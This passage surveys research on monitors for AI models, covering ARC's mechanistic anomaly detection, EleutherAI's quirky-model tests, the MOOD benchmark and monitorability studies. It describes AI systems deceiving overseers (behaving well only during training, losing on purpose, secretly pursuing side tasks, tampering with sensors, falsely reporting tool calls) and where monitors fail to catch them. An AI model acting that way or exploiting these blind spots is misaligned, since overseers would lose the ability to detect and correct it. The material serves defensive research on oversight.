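Another commenter was suspicious of how the post moves from asking whether a diamond stays put for the usual reasons to asking whether an AI reasons in its usual way. If a second AI has to check the first one's reasoning, a third may have to check the second, because an edge case might fool the second one too. If people can trust the second AI without a third, they probably know enough about building reasoning systems to have made the first one trustworthy. The regress would be hopeless if each AI also had to be more capable than the one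 it checked.

Christiano answered that there "isn't supposed to be a second AI". The monitor searches for an explanation of the model's behavior on the trusted data, and then for a part of that explanation that covers nearly all the trusted behavior but not the new case. Both searches are problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so nobody has to trust whatever produced the solution. He agreed that running the searches with the same AI techniques that produced the watched model would bring back the danger of deception.

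This answer works well when the monitor raises a flag, because anyone can check the partial explanation that comes with it. It is weaker when the monitor raises no flag. The search may have found nothing because the model is behaving normally or because the search wasn't good enough, and there may be no short proof of which it was. So although the checker can be simple, the search has to be powerful enough to find an anomaly when there is one. Checking an explanation also requires an exact definition of "explanation", which ARC doesn't have, according to the post.

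### Telling two mechanisms apart

The proposal needs a way to tell which of two mechanisms produced an output. Christiano wrote in the same discussion that an efficient algorithm could do this in every case he knew of with two clearly distinct mechanisms, and he asked for counterexamples.

One of his examples is a test for whether a number n is prime. The test checks whether xⁿ leaves the same remainder as x when divided by n, for some chosen number x. It always does if n is prime, but for a few non-primes, called Carmichael numbers, it also does for every x. Below 1,000 there are 168 primes and one Carmichael number, 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. A positive result therefore usually occurs because n is prime, but occasionally because n is a Carmichael number. If no efficient method could separate primes from Carmichael numbers, this would be the counterexample he wanted.

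A small change to Fermat's primality test lets it detect composite numbers such as 561 that would otherwise pass. The test can calculate 2⁵⁶⁰ by starting with 2³⁵ and squaring four times. When divided by 561, 2¹⁴⁰ leaves a remainder of 67, and its square, 2²⁸⁰, leaves 1. If n is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 are 1 and n − 1, so the 67 shows that 561 isn't prime. This check takes little extra work because the original test already calculates the 67 as an intermediate result. Similarly, a monitor that reads a network's activations can use intermediate results that the network computes anyway.

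Christiano wondered whether this was an accident of number theory or something more general. He was also interested in a stronger conjecture, that the program for telling the mechanisms apart never needs a description much longer than the model's own. If it is true, a monitor with the right program need not be larger than the model it watches. But a developer might not be able to find that program. The theorems on backdoor defense describe circuits for which a short program exists, but nobody without a secret key can feasibly find it.

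### Language models with a quirk

The AI research group EleutherAI tested simple versions of the idea on language models with two known ways of answering. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) report the fullest results in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when a question mentioned Alice and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it mentioned Bob. For instance, a question might ask whether Alice thinks a certain city has more than a certain number of people. The rule of thumb sometimes gives the right answer, so a model can answer a Bob question correctly for the wrong reason.

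In EleutherAI's earlier version of the test, a detector reached an average AUROC of 0.95, but it could have done so just by checking for the name "Alice". The new version used 16 names in place of Alice and 16 in place of Bob. The detectors learned from easy questions with four of the Alice names, and the researchers then tested them on hard questions with the other twelve Alice names and twelve of the Bob names. All the test names were new to the detectors, so they couldn't identify the Bob questions just by spotting an unfamiliar name.

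Some detectors used the model's activations directly, for example by computing their Mahalanobis distance from the activations on trusted questions. Others used attribution patching, which estimates how much the model's answer would change if the activity of some part of the network were replaced with another value, such as its average. These estimated effects were the detectors' inputs, and they give some information about how the model reached its answer.

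The table gives AUROCs for detectors that judge one question at a time. The models are Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Task | Average detector, Mistral | Average detector, Llama | Best detector, Mistral | Best detector, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
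| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere a city is in | 0.804 | 0.524 | 0.952 | 0.583 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.736 | 0.529 | 0.957 | 0.558 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 | 0.642 | 0.572 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.760 | 0.741 |

Detection was close to perfect on arithmetic with the right detector, and unreliable on everything else. No detector worked on every task. Some of the failures had causes other than the detectors. Over 99% of the easy science questions had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false", which would interfere with almost any detector. Llama also never properly learned to treat the two sets of names differently on the science, hemisphere and sentence tasks, so there was little to detect. But it did learn to treat them differently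 on the population and sentiment tasks, and the detectors still did badly.

Detectors did about as well on questions where both rules give the same answer as on questions where the answers differ. EleutherAI reports average AUROCs of 0.866 and 0.856 respectively for the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral. This is encouraging, because a monitor that only noticed wrong answers could not have done it. But the detectors may have been picking up something the Bob names had in common. Mistral never learned to answer modular addition questions very differently for the two sets of names, yet the best detector still reached an AUROC of 0.999 on those questions.

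### What better detectors added

EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* concludes that no mechanistic method consistently beat detectors that use only activations. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance on activations had the highest average AUROC of any method that judges one question at a time, at 0.871, and the best mechanistic methods reached about 0.85. Which detector did better varied by task. On the sentence task, the Mahalanobis detector reached only 0.568, while one mechanistic detector reached 0.925. On the hemisphere task, the same two detectors reached 0.988 and 0.853. A developer with no examples of the anomaly wouldn't know which to use, and simple ways of combining the two kinds of detector didn't help much.

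Judging a whole batch of questions together worked better. The best batch method rescales the activations so that the trusted questions vary equally in every direction, then looks for directions in which the test questions vary much more. If many test questions are anomalous in the same way, they form a cluster, which increases the variation in one direction. The method raised the average AUROC on Mistral to 0.936. On sentiment, it reached 0.975, compared with 0.760 for the best detector that judges one question at a time. But all the anomalies in each task come from a single faulty rule, and EleutherAI notes that the advantage might disappear if each anomaly were of a new kind. A batch method also doesn't help if a model misbehaves only once.

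EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* reports that more elaborate detectors performed about as well as the Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations. These detectors used normalizing flows or sparse autoencoders, the latter being networks that break activations down into many features, few of them active at once. Performance depended much more on how the watched model represented the two kinds of question than on the detector. One measure of this difference in representation is the squared distance between the average Alice activations and the average Bob activations, divided by the total variance. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and that few did badly when it was above 0.1.

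Llama had lower ratios than Mistral, although it is more capable. If stronger models generally separate their ways of answering less clearly, detection will get harder as models improve. Two models aren't enough to establish a trend, and Johnston and colleagues point out that an earlier study of a different kind of anomaly found detection easier with larger models. Still, EleutherAI found the result discouraging enough to give the work a lower priority. Llama's behavior had plainly changed on some of the tasks where detection failed, so a model can develop an important anomaly that these methods don't reliably detect.

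This is evidence against simple statistical detectors more than against Christiano's proposal, since none of them involved searching for an explanation of the model's behavior. The experiments are also artificial, because the researchers deliberately trained the quirk into the models. If a model came to deceive people during ordinary training, the difference between its two ways of answering might be larger or smaller.

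### A former researcher's objections

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory for a little over a year and became skeptical of it. He gives his reasons in a series of posts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, which ARC recommends to readers who want to understand the objections. The second post, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), deals with this proposal.

It begins with a special case called safe distillation, which avoids the question of what counts as an anomaly by defining one as a disagreement with a trusted model, T. T reasons at great length and is too slow for everyday use, so the developer trains a faster model, U, to give the same answers. The developer worries that U will behave well only until it detects that training is over. The monitor has to identify when U's answer differs from the one T would have given, in about the time U takes to answer.

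This is possible in principle, because U learned to solve the same problems as T. The information needed to predict T's answer should therefore be somewhere inside U, and the monitor has to be only as smart as U to find it. Matolcsi doubts that anyone can say where to look. Suppose T plays chess by working through every possible continuation, which takes exponential time, and U is a neural network that plays very well and often chooses the same move. To notice when U is losing on purpose, the monitor needs an explanation of why they normally agree, but U's activations are unlikely to correspond to any part of T's exhaustive search. If T and U can also search the web, the explanation has to include facts about what is on the web, which can't be learned by analyzing the two models.

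Without a trusted model, the monitor also has to separate harmful novelty from harmless novelty. In Matolcsi's example, a robber attacks the vault with a swarm of nanobots, and the AI shoots them down with its own swarm. The diamond stays in the vault, but it is hard to see how any rule could count this as the usual reason and still count camera tampering as unusual. His former colleagues agreed that such outlandish cases would cause false alarms. He expected them even when a robber used a slightly different drill, though he admits nobody can settle the disagreement until there is an algorithm to test.

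ARC's answer is that tampering is fragile. If the AI faked the readings of two cameras and one deletes half of its actions, one camera may show the diamond while the other shows an empty vault. If the AI honestly defended the diamond, deleting half of its actions may let the robber succeed, but the cameras will still agree. Matolcsi thinks this is clever and lists several problems with it:

- Trying every subset of the actions takes exponential time, although he suspects that a more efficient search would do.
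- If the AI hires people to tamper with the cameras, deleting part of that plan probably won't produce a contradiction.
- If the robber is the one tampering and the AI is defending the cameras, deleting half of the AI's actions leaves half the cameras exposed. They then disagree, and the monitor flags an honest AI.

He also questions whether a deceptive model that turns on its developers is doing anything unusual. It behaved well in training because that served its long-term aims, and it attacks because that now serves them better, so on this description its reason never changed. Christiano's rule gets around the problem by considering every partial explanation that fits the training data, including one in which the model always tells the truth. But the rule can also flag an honest model the first time it reaches a conclusion it never reached in training, such as that a robber has nanobots.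 A developer can't easily reduce these false alarms without missing more attacks, or the reverse.

One of ARC's researchers replied under the series that the best case for the agenda rests on an intermediate goal rather than the plan Matolcsi criticizes. That goal is a formal theory of explanations good enough to apply to neural networks, which would probably be useful for something.

### Where the work stands in 2026

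ARC has since moved in roughly that direction. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview published by ARC and written by its researcher Mike Winer, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan and "mostly on the back burner". Winer thinks a working version would cure deceptive alignment, but he reports that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that he can't begin to say how it would work.

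ARC now focuses on estimating a model's average behavior by analyzing its weights, without relying on samples of its outputs. ARC hopes to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, even if it has never done so in a test, and to train it until the estimate is low enough. This would still require a lot of access. It may be possible to scramble a finished network so thoroughly that no efficient analysis reveals how it works, so ARC plans to watch the whole training process and record each piece of structure as it forms.

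Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes the plan as two bets. The first, which he thinks is very likely right, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The second and riskier bet is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, so if training can produce a capable network, a similar search can find an explanation for it. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* had already identified the search for explanations as the step most likely to fail.

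That second bet is nearly a claim about how capable a monitor must be. If it is right, a developer could build the monitor without a stronger AI, using roughly as much computation as it took to train the watched model. Christiano gives the bet less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within a year.

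## Language-model monitors of different sizes tested on unforeseen failures

Nobody has yet built the monitors that Christiano's bet concerns, but researchers can already train language models of several sizes as monitors and count the failures each one catches. In May 2026, Feng and colleagues did this with the MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) benchmark, which measures how well monitors recognize kinds of misbehavior that their developers didn't foresee.

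### Training the monitors on restricted data

Off-the-shelf guard models are hard to test on unforeseen failures because they have already been trained on a vast range of known ones. A researcher would have to discover several new failures, and developers would probably train the next generation of models on them, making the test obsolete. Feng and colleagues instead trained their own monitors and controlled what went into the training data. Their main training set has 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. A language model wrote the responses with varying degrees of harmful intent, and a second model judged how harmful each one was.

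They kept seven kinds of failure out of the training data. In four of them, the prompt is already unusual:

- **Jailbreaks** disguise a harmful request, for example by encoding it.
- **False reports about tool calls** include telling the user that a failed call succeeded, or using a tool that doesn't exist.
- **Hidden tool calls** do something the user didn't ask for. In one example, the user asks whether 17 is prime, and the assistant also emails the user's data to someone else.
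- **Insecure code** answers an ordinary programming request with code that an attacker could exploit.

In the other three, the prompts come from the same source as the training prompts, and only the response is unusual. The assistant may write out a secret harmful plan before it answers (scheming), flatter the user absurdly (extreme sycophancy), or nudge the user toward self-destructive choices (controlling).

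The exclusion is imperfect, because the underlying models' pre-training data probably included most of these failures. Feng and colleagues argue, though, that a guard model learns what counts as harmful mainly from later training. They also had a language model search the training conversations for the excluded failures. It reported matches in under 3% of conversations for every type except controlling, which had 7.8%. Feng and colleagues attribute most of these matches to the checking model's errors. But their guard models also caught failures of the controlling type most often, so some of that success may not be generalization.

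### Computing and combining the scores

Each guard model is a pre-trained language model fine-tuned to score how likely a conversation is to be unsafe. The simplest attempt to detect unfamiliar conversations uses an ensemble of five guard models and takes the highest of their scores. The hope is that the models will disagree about an unfamiliar conversation, so that at least one gives it a high score.

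For the perplexity score, they fine-tuned a separate copy of the language model to predict the text of safe conversations, both the user's messages and the assistant's. Perplexity rises with the average surprisal of the tokens, and a token that the model gave a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. A conversation unlike the safe ones should be harder to predict and so have a higher perplexity.

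The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the guard model's activations are from its activations on safe conversations. It works best with the activations at the last token, where the guard model makes its decision. Using the original pre-trained model's activations instead gave almost no improvement over the guard model alone.

The last kind of monitor is a model fine-tuned to follow general instructions, with no specialized safety data. It receives a written set of principles and rates from 0 to 100 how well the conversation complies with them. In response to a second prompt, it reports how certain it is, and low certainty counts as a sign that the conversation is unfamiliar.

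To combine a guard model with a detector, Feng and colleagues add their scores:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ · S_OOD(x)

The weight λ is necessary because the scores have different scales. Mahalanobis distances typically run from 50 to 100, while the guard model's scores are much smaller. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 5. A conversation with a guard score of −4 and a distance of 60 gets a total of 2 and passes. One with the same guard score and a distance of 95 gets 5.5, so the monitor flags it. If the second conversation's guard score were −5, indicating higher confidence that it was safe, its total would be 4.5 and it would pass. A sum therefore differs from a rule that flags a conversation whenever either score is high.

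They choose the largest λ that doesn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations. This choice uses no examples of the seven excluded failures, so a developer could do the same.

### What the monitors caught

The table shows recall for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, a model with about nine billion parameters that Google released in 2024. The thresholds allow a 1% false positive rate on familiar safe conversations.

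| Failure | Guard alone | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both | Compliance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% | 50.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% | 33.2% |
| False reports about tool calls | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% | 14.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
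| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% | 10.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% | 20.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% | 13.8% |
| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% | 18.2% |

Adding both detectors to the guard model raised average recall from 38.8% to 45.7%, including the familiar failures in the first row. On the seven unforeseen types alone, it rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. The ensemble averaged 37.1% with the familiar failures included, slightly worse than a single guard model, because its five members nearly always agreed.

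Every method caught less than 20% of the cases of insecure code and of each kind of tool deception. For false reports about tool calls, the best method caught 2.7%, barely more than the 1% that flagging conversations at random would catch. Feng and colleagues use this kind of failure to illustrate their idea, with an anomaly monitor that flags an unfamiliar error message the guard model misses, but in the tests the combined monitors almost always missed such failures too.

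The improvement is also much smaller when the developer will accept fewer false alarms. At a false positive rate of 2%, the best combination had a recall of 56.3%, compared with 44.1% for the guard model alone. At 0.5%, the figures were 36.0% and 33.7%.

The compliance rating caught nothing in any category with five of the six base models that Feng and colleagues tried. They found that the nine-billion-parameter model occasionally gave safe conversations very low ratings, which forces the threshold to an extreme. If more than 1% of safe conversations get the worst possible rating, no usable threshold remains, and this may have happened with those five models. Yet *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that a frontier model, simply asked to monitor inputs, did significantly better than the specialized supervision products on the market. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but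 a monitor that relies on general judgment probably needs a stronger model than a trained classifier does.

### Why a few strange tokens disappear in the average

Perplexity worked well on sycophancy, where flattery appears throughout the response, and failed on tool deception, where only a few tokens are out of place. In one of the benchmark's examples, the user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a function that calculates mortgage payments. The call is correctly formatted and the function is on the assistant's list of available tools, so few of the tokens are surprising.

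Suppose a monitor flags conversations whose average surprisal exceeds 2.6 bits per token, a threshold that 99% of safe conversations stay below. Take a 400-token conversation that averages 2 bits. If ten of its tokens had 12 bits of surprisal each (a probability of about one in 4,000), the average would rise only to 2.25 bits and the monitor would not flag it. Ten such tokens would raise the average even less in a longer conversation. If 100 tokens were mildly odd, at 5 bits each, the average would be 2.75 bits and the monitor would flag the conversation.

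The Mahalanobis detector has a different weakness. When Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of their largest Qwen guard model, familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling responses also lay along this line, so the detector added little to the guard model's score. Tool deception and insecure code lay farther from the line, and the detector produced the largest relative improvements on them, although recall remained very low. Feng and colleagues suspect that the guard model's activations lose distinctions that didn't matter in training. The same objection applies to detectors built on image classifiers.

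### Is a bigger monitor better than an anomaly detector?

Feng and colleagues repeated the test with three sizes of Gemma 2 and three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The table gives average recall at a 1% false positive rate, again with the familiar failures included.

| Monitor | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 32B | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | Gemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 29.3% | 32.0% | 36.0% | 29.5% | 38.8% | 40.4% |
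| Guard + perplexity | 32.1% | 35.4% | 41.4% | 34.6% | 43.1% | 40.6% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis | 34.1% | 38.4% | 43.6% | 32.9% | 44.8% | 43.0% |
| Guard + both | 36.7% | 38.8% | 43.5% | 34.8% | 45.7% | 40.8% |

With Qwen, every one of these monitors improved with size. But the smallest guard model with both detectors caught about as much as the largest guard model alone (36.7% against 36.0%), although the larger model has about 21 times as many parameters. The 0.7-point difference is too small to mean much, because each threshold depends on the 20 or so highest-scoring of 2,160 safe conversations and would shift with a different sample.

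The perplexity score needs a second language model, so the small combination runs about three billion parameters in total, and the 32B guard model is about 11 times that size. The Mahalanobis detector adds almost no computation. With that detector alone, the smallest monitor beat the 7B guard model but not the 32B one.

The small combination and the 32B guard model also did well on different types of failure, which the averages don't show. The small combination was better on scheming (43.3% against 24.8%) and slightly better on jailbreaks, while the large guard model was better on controlling (86.3% against 74.2%). Neither caught even 1% of the tool deception or insecure code. Making the guard model bigger and adding a detector therefore help with somewhat different failures, and a developer who can run both should use both.

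Gemma is a partial exception. From 9B to 27B, the guard model improved a little, but all three combinations got worse. Feng and colleagues suspect poor training, since they used the same settings for every size. On most failures, the 27B combinations that include perplexity have almost identical recall to the guard model alone, which suggests that the rule for choosing λ gave the detectors hardly any weight.

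### Harmless but unfamiliar conversations

The 1% false positive rate applies only to familiar conversations. On the harmless Swahili conversations, the guard model had a false positive rate of 10.9% with perplexity and 98.4% with the Mahalanobis detector. After Feng and colleagues added 20 of these conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's training data, its rate fell to 7.6%, and average recall on the failures stayed at 44.8%.

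Twenty examples can matter among tens of thousands because the detector divides by the variance in each direction, and a few distant points can greatly increase a small variance. Suppose that 50,000 training conversations have a variance of 0.01 in some direction, and that Swahili conversations lie 10 units from the mean. Their squared distance is 100/0.01, or 10,000. Adding 20 of them to the training data raises the variance to about 0.05, which reduces the squared distance to about 2,000.

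So a developer can remove this kind of false alarm with little effort once somebody has reviewed a few flagged conversations. But the detector now treats Swahili itself as more familiar, which could also make it less likely to flag a harmful conversation in that language.

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) reports a seemingly much better result with a monitor that learns only from safe English text. The monitor uses three small text encoders and checks how each new text lies among its neighbors. On toxic prompts in 14 languages, its AUROC stayed between 0.977 and 0.982. But the safe texts in this comparison came from the monitor's own English collection. A monitor that flagged everything in Japanese would do very well on the Japanese part of such a test, so the result doesn't show that harmless Japanese prompts would pass.

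The same monitor did worse on carefully worded attacks. To catch 95% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard collection, it had to flag at least 58% of safe prompts.

### Would more varied training data be enough?

Commercial guard models train on far more kinds of failure than the ones in this experiment, which might help them recognize new kinds. To find out, Feng and colleagues added some of the seven excluded failures to the training data and tested the guard model on the others.

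Some of the seven datasets resemble each other, so an improvement might come from one similar dataset rather than from variety. To test this, the researchers trained six guard models, each with a different extra kind of failure, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. They compared this with a single guard model trained on all six extra kinds together. Both arrangements used the same examples, so if the single model did better, the variety itself must have helped.

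With Gemma 2 9B, the single model caught 82% of scheming, while the six separate models together caught 58%. The single model also caught more hidden tool calls (41% against 24%) but fewer jailbreaks (61% against 69%). The two approaches did about equally well on most of the other failures. The comparison is a little unfair to the single model because each of the six separate models may flag 1% of safe conversations, so together they may flag up to 6%.

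In the same experiment, the original guard model caught 0.6% of false reports about tool calls. After training on about 1,500 examples of *hidden* tool calls, it caught 28.4%. No anomaly detector or increase in size came close to that. The monitor had lacked relevant knowledge, which a fairly small dataset supplied.

### Varying the gap between monitor and model

MOOD varies the monitor's size but uses the same conversations throughout, so it can't show whether monitoring gets harder as the watched model becomes more capable than its monitor. The monitors read responses as well as inputs. The prompts for scheming, sycophancy and controlling are ordinary, so a monitor that saw only the prompts would have nothing to detect. In *PROOD*, Tint recommends reading both, because a disguised prompt can look harmless until you see the response.

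METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) tested monitors and agents of varying capability. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had agents secretly pursue a second task while working on an assigned one, and had other models look for signs of it. The detection rate rose with the monitor's capability and fell with the agent's. When the monitors couldn't read the agents' reasoning, the share of runs that escaped detection rose with the ratio of the agent's time horizon to the monitor's (roughly, the length of the tasks each can complete, measured by how long they take people). However, the set of tasks was small, and METR had done little to get the best performance out of the agents or the monitors.

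*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) found the same pattern when monitors read the reasoning of models trained to exploit loopholes in math tests. Larger monitors did better and stronger models were harder to catch, though a monitor with 72 billion parameters was not much better than one with 14 billion.

A third experiment kept the monitor fixed at two billion parameters. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate the sale of a car with a failing transmission. The seller had instructions to hide the defect, and the monitor read the seller's private reasoning and warned the buyer of any deception. The researchers checked 20 warnings for each seller. Thirteen were correct for a seller the same size as the monitor, 18 for a seller with 235 billion parameters, and 19 for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese lab Moonshot.

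The small monitor raised 179 warnings per 100 negotiations with the smallest seller and between 83 and 108 with the larger ones. Coffey and colleagues suspect that the larger sellers hid their deception better, but they may instead have deceived less often. The results don't show that the small monitor is better at watching large models, because the smallest seller often got confused about its role, which produced false alarms, and nobody counted the deceptions that the monitor missed.

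In these three experiments, the watched model writes the text its monitor reads, and a stronger model can write something subtler. An input monitor instead reads what users write, and a strange request is no harder to recognize because a stronger model will answer it. A weaker input monitor can still be at a disadvantage if the watched model understands requests that the monitor can't, such as a message in a cipher, but none of these experiments measures that.

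Capability may also matter less than instructions. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) tested nine models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all well behind the best of 2026. Each judged whether an assistant had given a user someone else's personal data. If the leaked value looks like an ordinary one, no monitor that sees only a single conversation can beat guessing. But some leaks were obvious, such as a blood type where a delivery address should be. A 20-line program caught all of these without false alarms, while the nine models averaged 60.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Xu found no sign that the more capable models did better, although only a large effect would be detectable with nine models. Telling the models to check whether the value was of the right kind raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%.

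*AgentTrust* (2026) compared models on a set of actions by AI agents and found that even a small model caught about as many of the dangerous actions as a larger one. Greater capability mainly reduced false alarms.

Access to the watched model's activations can also make up for a monitor's small size. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* trained linear probes, which compute little more than a weighted sum of those activations, to detect 18 signs of misaligned thinking. On out-of-distribution benchmarks covering five misaligned behaviors, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.935, matching a strong language-model judge.

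## Monitors that look only for changes that cause errors

The Swahili conversations that Feng and colleagues' Mahalanobis monitor flagged were unfamiliar but harmless. A developer could avoid such false alarms with a monitor that looks only for changes that make the watched model wrong or unsafe. This monitor may also have less to learn. In the 20-bit example, it could track one number instead of a million. But to separate harmful changes from harmless ones, it needs some information about the right answers.

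Ordinary drift monitoring doesn't supply this information. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out that developers track changes in the data because correct labels often arrive late or never, but these changes don't show how the model is affected. The cause of a change can also matter. If the average blood pressure in a hospital's records falls, the patients may be healthier, or a software fault may be recording missing readings as zero. A model might handle the first change well and the second badly. Leest and colleagues reproduce both kinds of change in older data with known labels and measure the model's performance on it.

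### The scope of a model

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) define a model's scope as the set of inputs that it answers correctly. They argue that a monitor should flag inputs outside the scope, whether or not they are out of distribution. Two networks trained on the same photographs usually have different scopes, so they need different monitors.

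An OOD detector can make two kinds of mistake by this standard. It may flag a photograph that is brighter than any in the model's training data even though the model classifies it correctly, so a correct answer goes unused. It may also miss an ordinary photograph that the model misclassifies, because the photograph resembles the training data.

Guérin and colleagues measured the effect by simulating a perfect OOD detector, which always correctly identified the dataset an input came from. They ran 54 tests, pairing each of three sets of normal images with nine sets of anomalies and using two networks. The anomalies were new classes of object, distorted images and adversarial attacks. The model is always wrong on new classes, so flagging every anomaly is correct. But in at least half of the new-class tests, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the model's errors, because those errors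 were on normal images. It missed more in the tests with distortions and attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers.

These percentages depend heavily on how common anomalies are. Take a model that is wrong on 5% of normal inputs and on every input of a new class. If half of the inputs are of the new class, a perfect OOD detector catches 95% of the errors. If only 1% are, it catches 17%. The missed errors are only partly a fault in the detector, because a developer can measure the error rate on normal inputs before release and decide whether to accept it, but nobody knows the error rate on a kind of input that hasn't arrived yet.

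The standard also changes which monitors score well. Guérin and colleagues compared six, including Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the representations of the training inputs. It clearly caught the largest share of errors but didn't stand out at catching OOD inputs. They improved a simple version of it by leaving out the training images that the model misclassified. One network misclassified only 127 of 50,000 images, but these were often outliers that made the boxes much larger. Leaving out the misclassified images raised average recall on errors from 75% to 77%, with little effect on the share of flags that were correct.

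### Catching every error takes a better classifier

A perfect scope monitor would have to be more capable than the model it watches. With two classes, reversing the answers the monitor flags would give a perfect classifier. Similarly, if on 3% of inputs a monitor misjudges whether the model is right, reversing the flagged answers gives a classifier that is wrong on those 3%. So a monitor that makes fewer mistakes than the model can be combined with it to make a better classifier than the model alone.

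However, a monitor can be useful even if it makes more mistakes than the model. Suppose the model is wrong on 5% of inputs, and the monitor flags 20% of inputs, including nine-tenths of the errors. The monitor is then wrong on 16% of inputs, mostly through false alarms, and reversing the flagged answers would introduce more errors than it fixed. But only 0.6% of the unflagged answers are wrong, so the monitor is useful if the operator can do without a fifth of the answers.

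### Detectron

Monitors that judge a whole batch have an easier task, since they only need to detect that errors have become more common. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduced Detectron, which does this without labels for the new inputs. Like Rejectron, on which it builds, Detectron looks for classifiers that fit the training data but disagree with the deployed classifier about the new inputs. Such disagreement is a sign that the deployed classifier may be wrong about those inputs.

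For a batch of 20 new inputs, Detectron works as follows.

1. Start with a copy of the deployed classifier f. Train it to keep giving correct answers on the training data while disagreeing with f on the new inputs. Stop if its performance on held-out normal inputs drops by more than 5%.
2. Set aside the new inputs on which it disagrees with f, and train another classifier to disagree on the rest. Continue until there are five classifiers or no inputs are left.
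3. Record the share of the batch on which at least one classifier disagreed with f.
4. Repeat the procedure on 100 batches of 20 normal inputs that f has never seen. Flag the new batch if its share is above the 95th percentile of these 100 results.

During training, each disagreement on a batch of 20 counts for 1/21 as much as a correct answer on a training example. Disagreeing on the entire batch therefore counts for less than getting one more training example right, so the new classifiers prioritize the training data. If there are only two classes, a classifier learns to disagree with f by learning the opposite label. With more than two, the training pushes it to spread its probability evenly over every class except the one f chose. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) proposes another way to train for disagreement in the multi-class case.

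The comparison with normal batches is essential because a large network can learn to disagree about almost anything. Ginsberg and colleagues found that with enough training, disagreement reached 100% on both normal and new inputs. The sign of a harmful change is that the network learns to disagree sooner than it does on normal inputs.

Which changes count as harmful depends on the kind of classifier. Suppose inputs are numbers, the training data covers 0 to 100, and the correct answer is "yes" between 40 and 60 and "no" elsewhere in that range. A batch of new inputs arrives near 150. If every classifier must answer "yes" on a single interval, none can fit the training data and answer "yes" at 150, because its interval would also have to include 80. They all answer "no", so the monitor doesn't flag the batch. If the classifiers may use two intervals, some that fit the training data will answer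 "yes" at 150, and the monitor flags the batch. A monitor limited to single intervals would therefore miss a harmful change if the true rule has a second interval around 150.

### What Detectron caught

Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron on three changes that they knew to be harmful:

- **New photographs.** CIFAR-10.1 is a set of 2,000 photographs that researchers collected to match CIFAR-10 as closely as possible. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 was 87% accurate on the original test photographs and 77% on these.
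- **Another hospital.** A model trained to find cancer in tissue images from three hospitals fell from 93% to 81% accuracy on images from another hospital.
- **Other countries' patients.** A model that used nine measurements to diagnose heart disease learned from patients in Cleveland and Hungary. Its AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.70 on patients in Switzerland and Long Beach, California.

The table shows how often each method flagged a batch of changed inputs when it was set to raise false alarms on 5% of normal batches. The Detectron column is for a version that compares how uncertain the classifiers' combined predictions are, which usually works better than counting disagreements. The next column gives the best result from the seven other methods in each row.

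| Changed inputs | Batch size | Detectron | Best other method | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs | 10 | 35% | 33% | 5% |
| New photographs | 20 | 56% | 52% | 3% |
| New photographs | 50 | 92% | 74% | 4% |
| Another hospital | 10 | 97% | 42% | 16% |
| Another hospital | 20 | 100% | 62% | 40% |
| Another hospital | 50 | 100% | 89% | 89% |
| Other countries' patients | 10 | 45% | 15% | 11% |
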